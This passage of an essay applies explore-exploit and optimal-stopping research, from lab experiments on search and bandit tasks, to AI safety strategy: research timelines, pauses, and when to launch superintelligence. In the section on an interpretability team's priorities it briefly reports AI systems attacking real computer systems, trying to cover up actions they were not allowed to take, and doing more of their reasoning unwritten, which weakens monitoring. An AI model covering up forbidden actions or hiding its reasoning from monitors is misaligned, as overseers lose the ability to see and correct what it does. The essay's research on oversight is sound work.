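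They inferred this growing cost from people's choices rather than measuring it directly. Part of the decline may also be a statistical artefact. If someone's stated minimum varies at random, the search is most likely to end when it is low. But this can't easily explain why standards fell so much faster when people had to wait.

In a final version, which is especially relevant to unknown deadlines, payments no longer shrank, but each search could end without warning and leave the student with nothing. The chance of ending was the same at every moment, and a search would last about 33 seconds on average if the student accepted no offer. The best threshold is constant in this case too, yet 36 students lowered their minimum by one experimental dollar about every 6.8 seconds. Students who waited at no cost while payments shrank lowered theirs at almost the same rate, one dollar every 6.3 seconds.

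The students had plenty of time to finish all 15 searches, which lasted only 22 seconds each on average, so they had little reason to worry that the laboratory session would soon end. Such a worry also wouldn't explain why their standards recovered at the start of each new search.

### A straight line where the best rule is a curve

Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, gave people a clear deadline and let them search at their own pace. In their first experiment, 129 people each went through 200 sequences of up to ten airline tickets. Prices averaged $180 and usually fell between $160 and $200. Participants could always see how many tickets were left, couldn't return to an earlier one, and had to take the tenth if they reached it.

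To pay the lowest price on average, a buyer should accept the first ticket only if it costs less than about $156. This limit should rise by only about $1 for the second ticket, but by $8 between the eighth and the ninth, when it reaches $180. People raised their limit by the same amount with each ticket, so they accepted too readily at the start and were too choosy near the end. At the ninth ticket, a buyer should accept any price below the average, and would therefore accept about half the time, but people accepted only 28% of the time.

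People didn't improve over the 200 sequences, perhaps because their mistake lowered their earnings by only 6% compared with the best rule. The same pattern appeared in a third experiment, which used typical prices of real products from Amazon.

*Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* points out that people can lower their standards linearly without backward induction. They need only a starting standard and a fixed amount to lower it by each time. They may still be doing this because they know the sequence will end, but they aren't working out what each remaining ticket is worth.

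Baumann and colleagues found further evidence of this simple rule when they made good tickets rare for one group and common for another. People searched longer when good tickets were rare, as a buyer using the best straight-line rule would. A buyer using the best rule overall would have searched longer when good tickets were common.

This evidence can't show how much of the decline comes from the deadline. Every sequence had ten tickets, so someone who had seen more tickets always had fewer left. The straight line could reflect either the number seen or the number left.

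### Giving up on an option for good

In *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues studied when people abandon an option for good. They gave 3,632 people 100 presses each to use on a series of buttons. Each press earned one point or nothing, and each button had its own fixed chance of success, which players had to estimate from its results. Players could ask for a new button at any time without using up a press, but could never go back to an old one.

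If a button's chance of success is equally likely beforehand to be any value from 0 to 1, a player should always keep a button that has never failed and quit one that has failed at least as often as it has succeeded. If a button has failed, but less often than it has succeeded, the decision depends on how many presses are left. The table gives the smallest number of remaining presses at which the player should quit.

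| Successes so far | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | Always quit | Always quit |
| 3 | 39 | 5 | Always quit |
| 4 | 94 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 190 | 19 | 6 |

A button with two successes and one failure has an expected success rate of 3/5, compared with 1/2 for a new button. Switching to a new button therefore lowers the expected score on the next press by 0.1. The switch is worthwhile if at least 12 presses remain, because the player then has enough time to benefit from finding a better button. With 11 or fewer, the player should stay.

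Near the cut-off, switching buttons and pressing the old one again are often almost equally good. Suppose a button has three successes and two failures. With five presses left, a player who switches can expect 3.05 points, and one who presses the old button again can expect 3.02. With four left, pressing the old button again is better, by 2.375 points to 2.368. Players would have trouble learning such a cut-off from their scores.

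At first sight, people behaved roughly as the rule recommends. They tried about 8 to 11 buttons on average, depending on how good the buttons were, and then usually settled on one. They also became less likely to abandon a button that had failed at least once as they ran out of presses.

But this pattern changed when Sukhov and colleagues accounted for each button's successes and failures. For middling buttons, people became slightly more likely to quit as the end approached. According to the fitted model, a player has about a 7% chance of quitting a button that has succeeded twice and failed once at any given decision when 90 presses remain, and about an 11% chance when 10 remain. The optimal strategy is to always quit this button with 90 presses left and always keep it with 10.

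Both findings can be true because players have better buttons later in the run. Suppose someone quits poor buttons 20% of the time early on and 25% later, and good buttons 2% early on and 3% later. If half of the early decisions concern poor buttons, the overall rate of quitting is 11%. If only a tenth of the later decisions do, the rate falls to about 5%, even though the person has become more likely to quit either kind. A fall in exploration during a run is therefore poor evidence that people are thinking about the deadline.

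The small increase in quitting middling buttons may not mean anyone changed their behaviour either. The fitted model pools all the players, who differ in how readily they quit. Players who settle early have pressed the same button dozens of times by the end of the run, so most late decisions about buttons with only a few results come from players who have switched often all along.

People also made a mistake that had nothing to do with the deadline. When a button had failed two more times than it had succeeded, they kept it about half the time, even though quitting carried no penalty and was the right choice however many presses remained. Sukhov and colleagues suggest that people may have been too optimistic, reluctant to waste the presses they had already used, or insensitive to what they were missing elsewhere.

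### Endings and old favourites

Endings in daily life can also change what people want from an experience. In *Ending on a familiar note*, Winet and O'Brien (2023) ran eight experiments with 5,889 people and found that a last chance to enjoy something makes old favourites more attractive. Winet (2023) describes the experiments in detail in *Essays on Novelty and Familiarity Seeking in Temporal and Social Contexts*. In one, people imagined choosing between a restaurant they had loved and a new one they would love to try, and made similar choices about films, museums and other activities. When this was their last opportunity for a while, the share of choices that went to the old favourite rose from 34% to 42% among online participants and from 25% to 45% among business students.

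The effect also appeared in choices with real consequences. In a raffle for a restaurant gift card, 67% of people who had just thought about how rarely they would eat out in the coming month chose a familiar restaurant, compared with 49% of those who had thought about how often they would eat out. In another experiment, 580 people agreed to give up music for a week if a lottery selected them. Before the week began, 60% of those selected chose to hear an old favourite instead of a new song, compared with 40% of the others.

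The models predict a change in this direction, but the value of information doesn't explain it well. Someone who discovers a song today and then goes a week without music can still enjoy the song for years afterward. The break delays the benefit but hardly reduces it, so it gives almost no reason to avoid a new song. In most of the other experiments, the ending was temporary too.

An experiment about a walk gives even clearer evidence of another cause. Participants imagined that construction work left them only one route, and rated how well it suited the occasion. With only one route available, they couldn't use anything they learned to choose a better one. Yet the route's connection to their own life affected the rating more than twice as much when this was the last walk of the season, while how interesting its sights, smells and sounds were mattered only slightly more. An ending can therefore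 change how much people value the experience itself, whereas in the bandit models it changes only how much they can gain by learning.

People in the music experiment also said sentimental feelings mattered more to their choice when they were about to take a break from music. This evidence is less convincing because a programming error made everyone facing the break give their reason after choosing a song, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason. In a separate experiment, people facing an ending said they cared more about making a safe choice, which would also favour something familiar.

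Endings don't always have this effect. Winet cites research in which people about to move away became more likely to visit local landmarks they had never seen. They could learn little from those visits that would help on later trips, but they were running out of chances to go.

### Changing only the deadline

The best evidence that people respond to the deadline comes from comparing decisions that differ only in how many choices remain. In the Horizon Task, tiredness can't easily explain why people explore more in long games, because researchers compare only the first free choice. But a wish to play safe on the last choice might explain part of the difference, because a short game's only free choice is also its last. This would fit the caution that Witte and colleagues found in short games.

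The restaurant experiment by Christian and colleagues makes time spent searching a less likely explanation for lower standards. People's standards fell with the proportion of the stay remaining, so they fell about four times as fast per night on a 7-night stay as on a 28-night one. If people had just become tired of searching, their standards should have fallen at a similar rate per night on both, so they must have been taking the length of the stay into account.

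Outside the laboratory, Davis and Krolikowski found that reservation wages fall faster when unemployment benefits run out sooner. This difference is more informative than the decline itself, because growing tired of unemployment could explain why standards fall, but not so easily why they fall faster for people whose benefits end sooner. These people may differ in other ways, though, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from an experiment that changed only the deadline.

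These comparisons and Marcu and Noussair's experiment suggest that people take the horizon into account, though they may not do it by working out what a discovery would be worth. The declines that Brown and colleagues, Sukhov and colleagues, and Winet and O'Brien found have good alternative explanations, and the results of the ticket experiment are consistent with people simply lowering their standards at a steady rate.

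## What would these models advise for AI safety strategy?

Participants in the experiments knew what the options were, how many rounds they had and what a point was worth. People who work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, have to settle all of this themselves before they can use a bandit or stopping problem as a guide. Many of them treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their deadline. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. A forecast of when such systems will arrive is called a *timeline*.

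### Choosing the arms and the rounds

The same terms mean different things for a researcher, a funder and the field as a whole.

| | Researcher choosing a topic | Funder choosing grants | Field choosing between strategy research and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | A research approach | An organisation or research area | Studying what to do, or one of the possible actions |
| Round | The time needed to judge an approach | A grant cycle | A year of the field's work |
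| Reward | Risk reduced by the research | Risk reduced by the grants | Risk reduced by everyone's actions |
| Horizon | Rounds in which research can still help | Cycles in which grants can still help | Years of action that better strategy could improve |

The horizon may be shorter than the time until AGI, because developers need time to adopt a new safety method. It may also be longer if a developer builds AGI and then spends a year making it safer before releasing it.

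A funder can back several arms at once, exploring with part of the budget and spending the rest on the best grants known so far. The field's choice between strategy research and action is closer to the one posed by Navarro and Newell's machine with two lights, where players either watched to learn which colour was more likely or bet on one. Strategy research, like watching, does little good until someone acts on it, so it's worth less when fewer years of action remain. Unlike those players, though, people in AI safety usually learn something by acting too.

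Feynman's restaurant threshold gives a rough idea of how much the horizon could matter to a researcher. Suppose the quality of research approaches is evenly spread from 0 to 1, one quarter of a year is enough to judge an approach exactly, and the researcher can always return to an earlier one. With five years (20 quarters) left, the threshold is 0.82, so the researcher should keep trying new approaches unless the best so far is in roughly the top fifth. With one year left, the threshold is 0.67, so the top third is good enough. On average, the researcher would try four or five approaches in five years and about two in one year.

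This is only an illustration, and it assumes that every approach does some good and that the researcher can tell how much. The answer also depends on how long it takes to judge an approach.

| Time needed to judge an approach | Good enough with five years left | Good enough with one year left |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Top 11% | Top 22% |
| One quarter | Top 18% | Top 33% |
| Six months | Top 24% | Top 41% |
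| One year | Top 31% | Top 50% |

Faster research can offset a nearer deadline. Someone who needs a month to judge an approach can try twelve in one year, while someone who needs a year can try only five in five years, so the first should be choosier. If AI tools cut the time needed from three months to one, a researcher with 20 months left should be as choosy as one with five years left and no such tools.

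How much the approaches vary in quality matters even more. If a few are far better than all the others, as in the power-law city, a researcher who judges one approach a quarter should hold out for one in the top 3% with five years left, and one in the top 11% with one year left.

Sharing results also strengthens the case for exploring. Suppose ten teams can all switch to whichever approach turns out best, and they have four quarters left. One of them should try something new unless the best approach so far is already in the top 15%. A team working only for itself would stop exploring once its best approach was in the top third.

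### The 37% rule and a 15-year timeline

One software engineer moving into AI safety used the secretary problem to estimate how long to explore before settling down to a hard problem. The engineer expected dangerous AGI in about 15 years, so the 37% rule suggested exploring for five to six years. But the engineer noticed that the answer depended on when the exploring had begun. Counting four earlier years as exploration made the whole period 19 years, with about three left to explore. Counting a degree as well made it 23 years, with less than one year left to explore.

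Several of the rule's assumptions fail here, as they do for a diner choosing restaurants. A researcher can do useful work on the second-best problem, can often return to a dropped topic, and may do some good while exploring.

The most damaging assumption is that a good choice is worth the same no matter when it is made. Someone who settles on a topic after six of the 15 years has only nine left to work on it. In Feynman's problem, where the payoff from every round adds to the total, a researcher with 60 quarters would try about eight approaches over two years.

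The rule also assumes a known deadline, but the engineer's 15 years was a median. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 30 years, the median would still be 15 years. The optimal looking period would then be about four years, according to the secretary problem with an unknown number of applicants, because AGI might arrive before the engineer had settled on anything.

The engineer was commenting on a different planning method. People using it estimate the chance that AGI arrives in, say, 2027, 2032 or 2042, and write down what they would do if they were certain of each date. They then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk, multiply that by the chance of its date, and follow the plan with the highest result.

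This method can give the wrong answer when a plan for one date would also help at another. Suppose the chances of AGI arriving early, in the middle or late are 30%, 40% and 30%. The early plan would do 10 units of good, but only if AGI came early. The middle plan would do 6 units if AGI came on the middle date. The early plan therefore scores 3.0 and the middle plan 2.4. But if the middle plan would also do 5 units of good on the late date, its score rises to 3.9, and it is the better choice.

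The method also leaves out exploration. Someone certain of the date would gain nothing from learning more about it, so none of the three plans would include work whose main benefit is better evidence about timelines. But that evidence might change the plans of someone who is unsure of the date.

### Which deadline to plan for

Some people argue for planning as if AGI will come soon, even if it probably won't. If it doesn't, they can still turn to slower projects, whereas someone who starts with a slow project may have no time to switch if AGI does come soon. The same reasoning applies to the restaurant visitor who will stay either two nights or 20 and sometimes does best to wait a night before exploring.

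But the visitor can put off exploring because trying a new restaurant takes only one night. Training researchers, building a movement or negotiating some international agreements takes years, and each step has to wait for the one before. If people start five years later, they will probably finish about five years later.

How much good someone can do also depends on when AGI arrives. If it comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety, so each can contribute more, and the world they have to plan for will be much like today's. If it comes later, junior people will have gained experience and influence, and funders will have had time to build organisations that can use large sums well. An experienced researcher who can start work today therefore has more reason to plan for an early date than a funder with billions to spend, even if they agree on how likely each date is.

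The philosopher Toby Ord divided the work similarly in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Ord argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone who spends a decade on a specific safety problem may find that it was the wrong problem, or that others would have solved it anyway. Direct work therefore tends to be worth more when the threat is close. Choosing a better direction, gaining skills and recruiting people are worth more early, because the benefits last longer or compound. Ord also thought some research that has to go through many stages should start early, but he was least sure of this.

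Part of this argument matches the bandit models, since finding a better direction helps more when there is more time to follow it. Nearsightedness is a separate reason, because people learn more about a distant threat just by waiting for it to come closer, while a bandit player learns only by trying an arm.

Ord thought that specific research done too early could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These figures were guesses, and Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord expected the best career advice to shift towards specialist technical work over the decades.

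By March 2026, when Ord published *Broad Timelines*, Ord's median forecast for "transformative" AI was 2038, only 12 years away. This meant AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and already doubling the pace of scientific progress. Ord put an 80% chance on its arriving between three and 100 years from then. Because this range is so wide, Ord argues, people should neither plan for a single date nor wait for the uncertainty to clear. Governments and universities should do more to prepare for an early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

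Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

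The 80% figure suits a project that brings a benefit once, as long as it finishes in time. It is too high for one that brings a benefit every year until the deadline. A five-year project of that kind is worth five times as much if transformative AI is ten years away rather than six, because people can use the result for five years instead of one. Ord also points out that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which in some cases is a stronger reason to work immediately than the risk of finishing too late.

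### A research team turns to nearer goals

The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models. On 3 December 2026, it announced a change that looks like a response to a short horizon. The team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how neural networks work by breaking them down into understandable parts. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

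One of Lindsey's main reasons is that safety staff increasingly need interpretability to catch misbehaviour as it happens. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for this, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know why. Another main reason is that the team has made progress in translating a model's internal activity into text, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

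A bandit player with a thousand rounds left would also switch arms after learning that one was worse than expected and another better, so the change is weak evidence that the team thinks time is short. The preference for results within 18 months still matters because it counts against slower projects, even those that might achieve more.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Its team moved from ambitiously trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific problems that stand in the way of AGI going well. Both teams may have made the right choice for themselves, but if anyone found a full explanation of how models work, other groups could use it too. The field may therefore have reason to keep someone on the slower project even when most teams have reason to leave it, as in the example of the ten teams.

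### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses a timing model to ask when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, if it might kill everyone but might also cure disease and ageing. He compares this to a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation, where waiting may bring a better surgeon but the patient may die first.

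The simplest version allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if the launch succeeds and keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance of disaster, so *x* must be below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success extended remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, *x* would have to be below about 33%.

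Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch by 5 percentage points. A person with 40 years of life expectancy has about a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, which lowers their chance of living to see a safe launch by only about 1.3 points, so waiting is better. Once the risk is down to 10%, waiting another year raises the chance of a safe launch by only one point, which is less than the two or more points the person loses by possibly dying first, so launching is better.

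The same assumptions, with no discounting of later years, give the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | About 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | About 4 years |

The optimal wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and if it is fast, the risk soon falls low enough to stop waiting. Bostrom finds the same pattern across a wide range of cases, with most waits shorter than ten years.

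The horizon in this model is the time people have left to live. With yearly safety progress of 10%, someone with 40 years left should want to wait until the risk is below 19%, while someone with 10 years left should accept a launch at 48% risk. Bostrom likewise concludes that, other things being equal, old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people. If medicine were about to slow ageing without superintelligence, everyone would have reason to wait longer.

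In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. Progress is very fast for weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, and then slows. In many cases, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it. This plan assumes an early burst of safety progress, which nobody has yet observed for AGI. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

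In the models so far, waiting makes the system safer but doesn't reveal how safe it is. Bostrom adds exploration in the strict sense by letting developers test the system as they improve it. He assumes the risk is equally likely to start at any of seven levels between 1% and 99%, and a system with a 20% chance of causing disaster fails a test 20% of the time. An immediate test would lower the estimated risk from 50% to about 20% if the system passed, and raise it to about 80% if it failed. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

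All of these results count only the interests of people alive now. If future generations count too, extinction is a much greater loss, and Bostrom's 2003 work showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he originally planned to analyse this case too, and that choosing the best date overall would mean considering other important factors. The 97% limit is therefore not a general recommendation about how much risk to accept.

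Anthropic has since announced a broadly similar pause. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). By Bostrom's reasoning, the right length for such a pause depends on how fast the risk falls during it and on what the company learns from testing.

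## Where do the models fail to fit AI safety strategy?

In the rough calculations for AI safety researchers, every approach does some good and only the amount is unknown. But real safety work can also do harm. Research that makes AI systems more reliable may encourage companies to release dangerous ones sooner, and a developer that pauses may let a less careful one take the lead. When there is severe uncertainty about whether an action does good or harm on balance (*sign uncertainty*), a short horizon is a much weaker reason to stop studying and act.

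### Study first or act now

Suppose *T* years remain, and a policy would do either one unit of good every year, with probability *p*, or one unit of harm every year. People can adopt it now, or first spend *k* years on a study that reveals which it does, then adopt it only if it does good.

If the policy is harmful, studying first avoids *T* years of harm. If it is beneficial, studying first gives up *k* years of benefit. Studying first is therefore better when (1 − *p*)*T* is greater than *pk*, or

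*T* > *kp*/(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.6, studying first is better only if the horizon is more than 1.5 times as long as the study. With three years left, for example, acting now is worth 0.6 units on average, and a one-year study followed by the right decision is worth 1.2. When *p* is 0.9, the horizon must be more than nine times as long, because the study will probably only delay something useful.

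Under the same condition, people with ten years left should skip a one-year study only if they are more than 91% sure that the policy does good. With three years left, the threshold is 75%. A shorter horizon favours action here, as in the bandit models, but someone who is 60% sure should study first in both cases.

If *p* is one half or less, any study that finishes before the deadline is worth doing, because acting without evidence gains nothing on average at one half and loses on average below it. At one half, a one-year study gains 4.5 units with ten years left and only 0.5 with two years left.

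### When the study can be wrong

Real studies of strategy rarely settle a question. Suppose the study gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether the policy is good or bad. If people follow its advice, they get an average of *pa* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) units per year afterwards, which simplifies to *p* + *a* − 1. Acting now brings 2*p* − 1 units per year, so studying first is better when

*T* > *k*(*p* + *a* − 1)/(*a* − *p*),

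as long as *a* is greater than *p*. The table gives the shortest horizon that justifies a study, as a multiple of the study's length.

| Chance that the policy does good | Study always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 | Never worthwhile |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3 | 5 | Never worthwhile |
| 90% | 9 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

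If the policy has a 60% chance of doing good and the study is right 60% of the time, an unfavourable result lowers that chance to exactly 50%. Adopting the policy and dropping it are then equally good, so the study can't improve the decision, however many years remain.

Judging safety work is hard even for specialists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and the paper estimated that human researchers would be right on 77%. If these figures were accuracy at telling good policies from harmful ones, and *p* were 0.6, a study by the human judges would need a horizon 2.2 times its own length to be worthwhile, and a study by the model would never be worthwhile. But researchers can agree about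 a proposal and still be wrong about what it would do, so the true accuracy of the humans or the model could be quite different.

### Larger harms and the option of doing nothing

A bad policy may do more harm than a good one does good. If the harm is *h* units per year, a perfect study is worthwhile when it finishes before the deadline and *T* is greater than *kp*/((1 − *p*)*h*). When *p* is 0.9, the horizon must be more than nine times as long as the study if the harm is one unit, but only 1.8 times as long if the harm is five units. At the same *p*, acting without evidence is worse than doing nothing if the harm is more than nine units.

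Large harms also change which imperfect studies are useful. When *p* is 0.9, a study that is right 80% of the time can't improve the decision if the benefit and harm are equally large, but it can if the harm is between 2.25 and 36 times the benefit. Below that range, people should adopt the policy even after an unfavourable result. Above it, they should do nothing even after a favourable one, because there is still a 2.7% chance that the policy is harmful.

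Doing nothing scores zero in this calculation only because it is the baseline for measuring good and harm. It still leaves the existing risk from AI in place, and the policy may have been the best chance of reducing that risk.

A good reply to this whole argument is that people can often learn by acting, as a bandit player does. If a one-year trial reveals as much as a one-year study, and the policy is more likely to do good than an equal amount of harm, the trial is better because it also brings some benefit on average. If the possible harm is larger, they can run the trial on a small scale. But a trial has this advantage only if people can stop it and undo its effects. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous method once others have copied it, and an organisation with staff and donors may be hard to close even when the evidence favours closing it.

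### When success and failure are hard to recognise

Someone who tries to prevent a catastrophe may never find out whether it would have happened without them, whereas a diner knows right away whether a meal was good. Suppose a safety programme either has no effect or halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and the two are equally likely at first. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that the programme works has risen only from 50% to about 53%.

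Researchers can get around part of this problem by measuring something more frequent, such as how many planted examples of misbehaviour a monitoring system catches. This restores fast feedback, but as with the fallible study above, more results won't fix a measure that is a poor guide to catastrophes.

Failure is also hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who needs a single breakthrough. Each approach is either sound or flawed, developing a new one takes resources, and sound approaches take longer to succeed if the problem is hard. If the person knows how hard the problem is, they should give each approach the same amount of time and permanently drop any that hasn't succeeded by then. If they don't know, a failure may mean that the approach was flawed or that the problem is hard and the approach needed more time.

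In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach takes half a unit of time on average if the problem is easy and one unit if it is hard. The person should spend 1.06 units on the first approach. If it hasn't worked by then, the chance that it is sound has fallen from 75% to 41%, and the person should spend the same time on a second. If that doesn't work either, the chance that the first is sound rises to 43%, because the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 69%. That also makes a third approach less promising, so the person should go back and divide their time between the first two for a while before developing another.

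The Gittins index doesn't fit AI safety strategy because it treats each arm separately, while a result on one safety approach can change what a team believes about all the others. A team that follows a standard bandit rule could abandon a sound approach too early and never reconsider it.

Wu also finds that more time pressure doesn't always mean less exploration, even when the difficulty is known. The person in the model discounts later success, which is equivalent to a constant chance that time runs out. Suppose each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, a sound one takes one unit of time on average to produce a breakthrough, and starting a new one reduces the payoff by a fifth of a breakthrough's value. By Wu's formula, someone who expects to have ten units of time left should give up on an approach after about 2.9 units, compared with about 2.3 for someone who expects two units and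 about 3.2 for someone who expects only half a unit. Moderate pressure makes it worse to linger on an approach that isn't working, but when pressure is extreme, it's better to delay the loss from starting a new one.

### When most of the benefit comes at one date

The study calculation assumes that a good policy helps every year. Some safety work may matter mainly on one occasion, such as the launch of the first superintelligent system. In that case, studying first loses no benefit as long as it leaves time to carry out the policy. If the study takes one year and carrying out the policy takes two, people should study first whenever more than three years remain, even if they are 90% sure that the policy is good. If the policy helped every year, they should study first only if more than nine years remained.

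For the same reason, someone who cares only about a final choice should explore until shortly before it. In safety work, though, it usually takes time to turn a good idea into something that a company or government can use. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) models this problem with an entrepreneur who has to solve a problem by a deadline. The entrepreneur can divide effort between "doing" (working on an initial idea that may be fatally flawed) and "thinking" (looking for an alternative). An alternative found late may be useless because too little time is left to develop it.

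If effort doesn't reduce the entrepreneur's payoff, the entrepreneur should think first and switch to doing as time runs out, much as the bandit models suggest. But if effort does reduce the payoff, the deadline is distant and the initial idea looks promising, the entrepreneur should start by doing, because the idea may succeed quickly and make it unnecessary to look for another. If it doesn't, the entrepreneur should switch to thinking, and if no alternative turns up in time, return to the initial idea for the remaining time.

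A closer deadline can make people explore *earlier*, because an entrepreneur who starts with a favourite idea may find an alternative too late to use it. A safety team with a favourite method might reasonably try it first if it has five years, but might do better to look for alternatives at once if it has three. When the deadline is very close, it only makes sense to try the favourite method.

In practice, the benefits of safety work are spread over time. AI systems already in use can do damage, so better safeguards may help this year as well as at a later launch. The more they help now, the more benefit we lose by spending time on a study, and the closer the problem is to an ordinary bandit.

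### When many groups act at once

A study that would be too slow for one group may be worthwhile for a whole field. Suppose *n* groups could adopt the same policy, one of them studies it while the others go ahead, and all of them drop it if the study finds that it is harmful. The study is then worthwhile when

*T* > *k*(1 + (2*p* − 1)/(*n*(1 − *p*))).

With ten groups and *p* at 0.9, the horizon has to be only 1.8 times as long as the study, compared with nine times for a single group, because the study delays only one group's work while all ten can avoid the harm.

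This depends on the other nine groups being willing to act on the study's findings. If they would carry on regardless, the study helps only the group that did it, and the ratio is nine again. Groups that decide separately can also make matters worse. Suppose ten groups independently study a harmful policy, each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it does good, and one group acting alone is enough to do the damage. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 89%. Having more people explore is useful here only if they pool their results before anyone acts.

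### When strategy can move the deadline

The models assume that choices don't affect the time horizon, just as a visitor can't make a holiday longer by choosing a good restaurant. But people working on AI safety may be able to delay dangerous systems, for example by persuading developers to pause, and may also speed them up by accident.

Delaying the deadline is valuable in itself. Suppose a team does one unit of good a year and could instead spend a year on a campaign with an even chance of delaying the deadline by three years. The team would give up one unit of good and gain 1.5 on average, so the campaign is worth half a unit more than ordinary work. In this example, that advantage is the same with two years left as with ten, as long as the campaign can still finish, whereas the value of an ordinary discovery shrinks as the deadline approaches.

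Extra time can also change which studies are worthwhile. If six years are left and a policy has a 90% chance of doing good, a one-year study of the policy isn't worthwhile. The study becomes worthwhile if a pause would add four years, so people may do better to seek the pause first and study the policy afterwards.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month safety pause during a period of very fast AI progress. If everything researchers learn about safety stays useful throughout, the pause should start immediately, even if safety research later becomes three times as productive. If half of that knowledge goes out of date and productivity triples, it is better to wait about nine months. The pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for starting at once. These figures depend on many assumptions, but in this scenario the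 exact starting date matters much less than having the pause.

Most people have little influence over the deadline, so a researcher choosing a topic can reasonably treat it as fixed. A leading developer can't, but its rivals limit its influence. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader with a follower six months behind can pause alone for about 12 months before being overtaken. That number depends heavily on the assumed speed at which the follower catches up. It's also unclear whether a pause helps overall if the follower is less careful than the leader.

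### Does calendar time measure the horizon?

AI can help researchers complete more rounds of research in a year, but how many more depends on which steps it speeds up. Suppose a safety team takes 12 weeks to judge an approach, with eight spent building and running experiments and four spent checking the results. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast, a round takes 4.8 weeks and the team can complete 2.5 times as many in a year. But if AI also speeds up AI development enough to halve the time before the deadline, the team can complete only a quarter more rounds than it could have without AI. People negotiating an international agreement may gain little from the same tools, in which case they would have time for only about half as many rounds of negotiation.

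AI seems to be speeding up AI development. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

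Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers that researchers there must be working about ten times as fast. Progress is only about twice as fast because it also depends on computing power, which hasn't sped up in the same way, and because each further improvement is harder to find. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain. If it is roughly right, working ten times as fast doesn't give researchers ten times as many rounds, because they still have to wait for experiments.

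Three other studies help to show which parts of a research round AI speeds up.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. A separate AI agent did all the coding so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. On eight AI research tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An experiment budget that took an expert 40 hours to use would correspond to about 17 hours for the model. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

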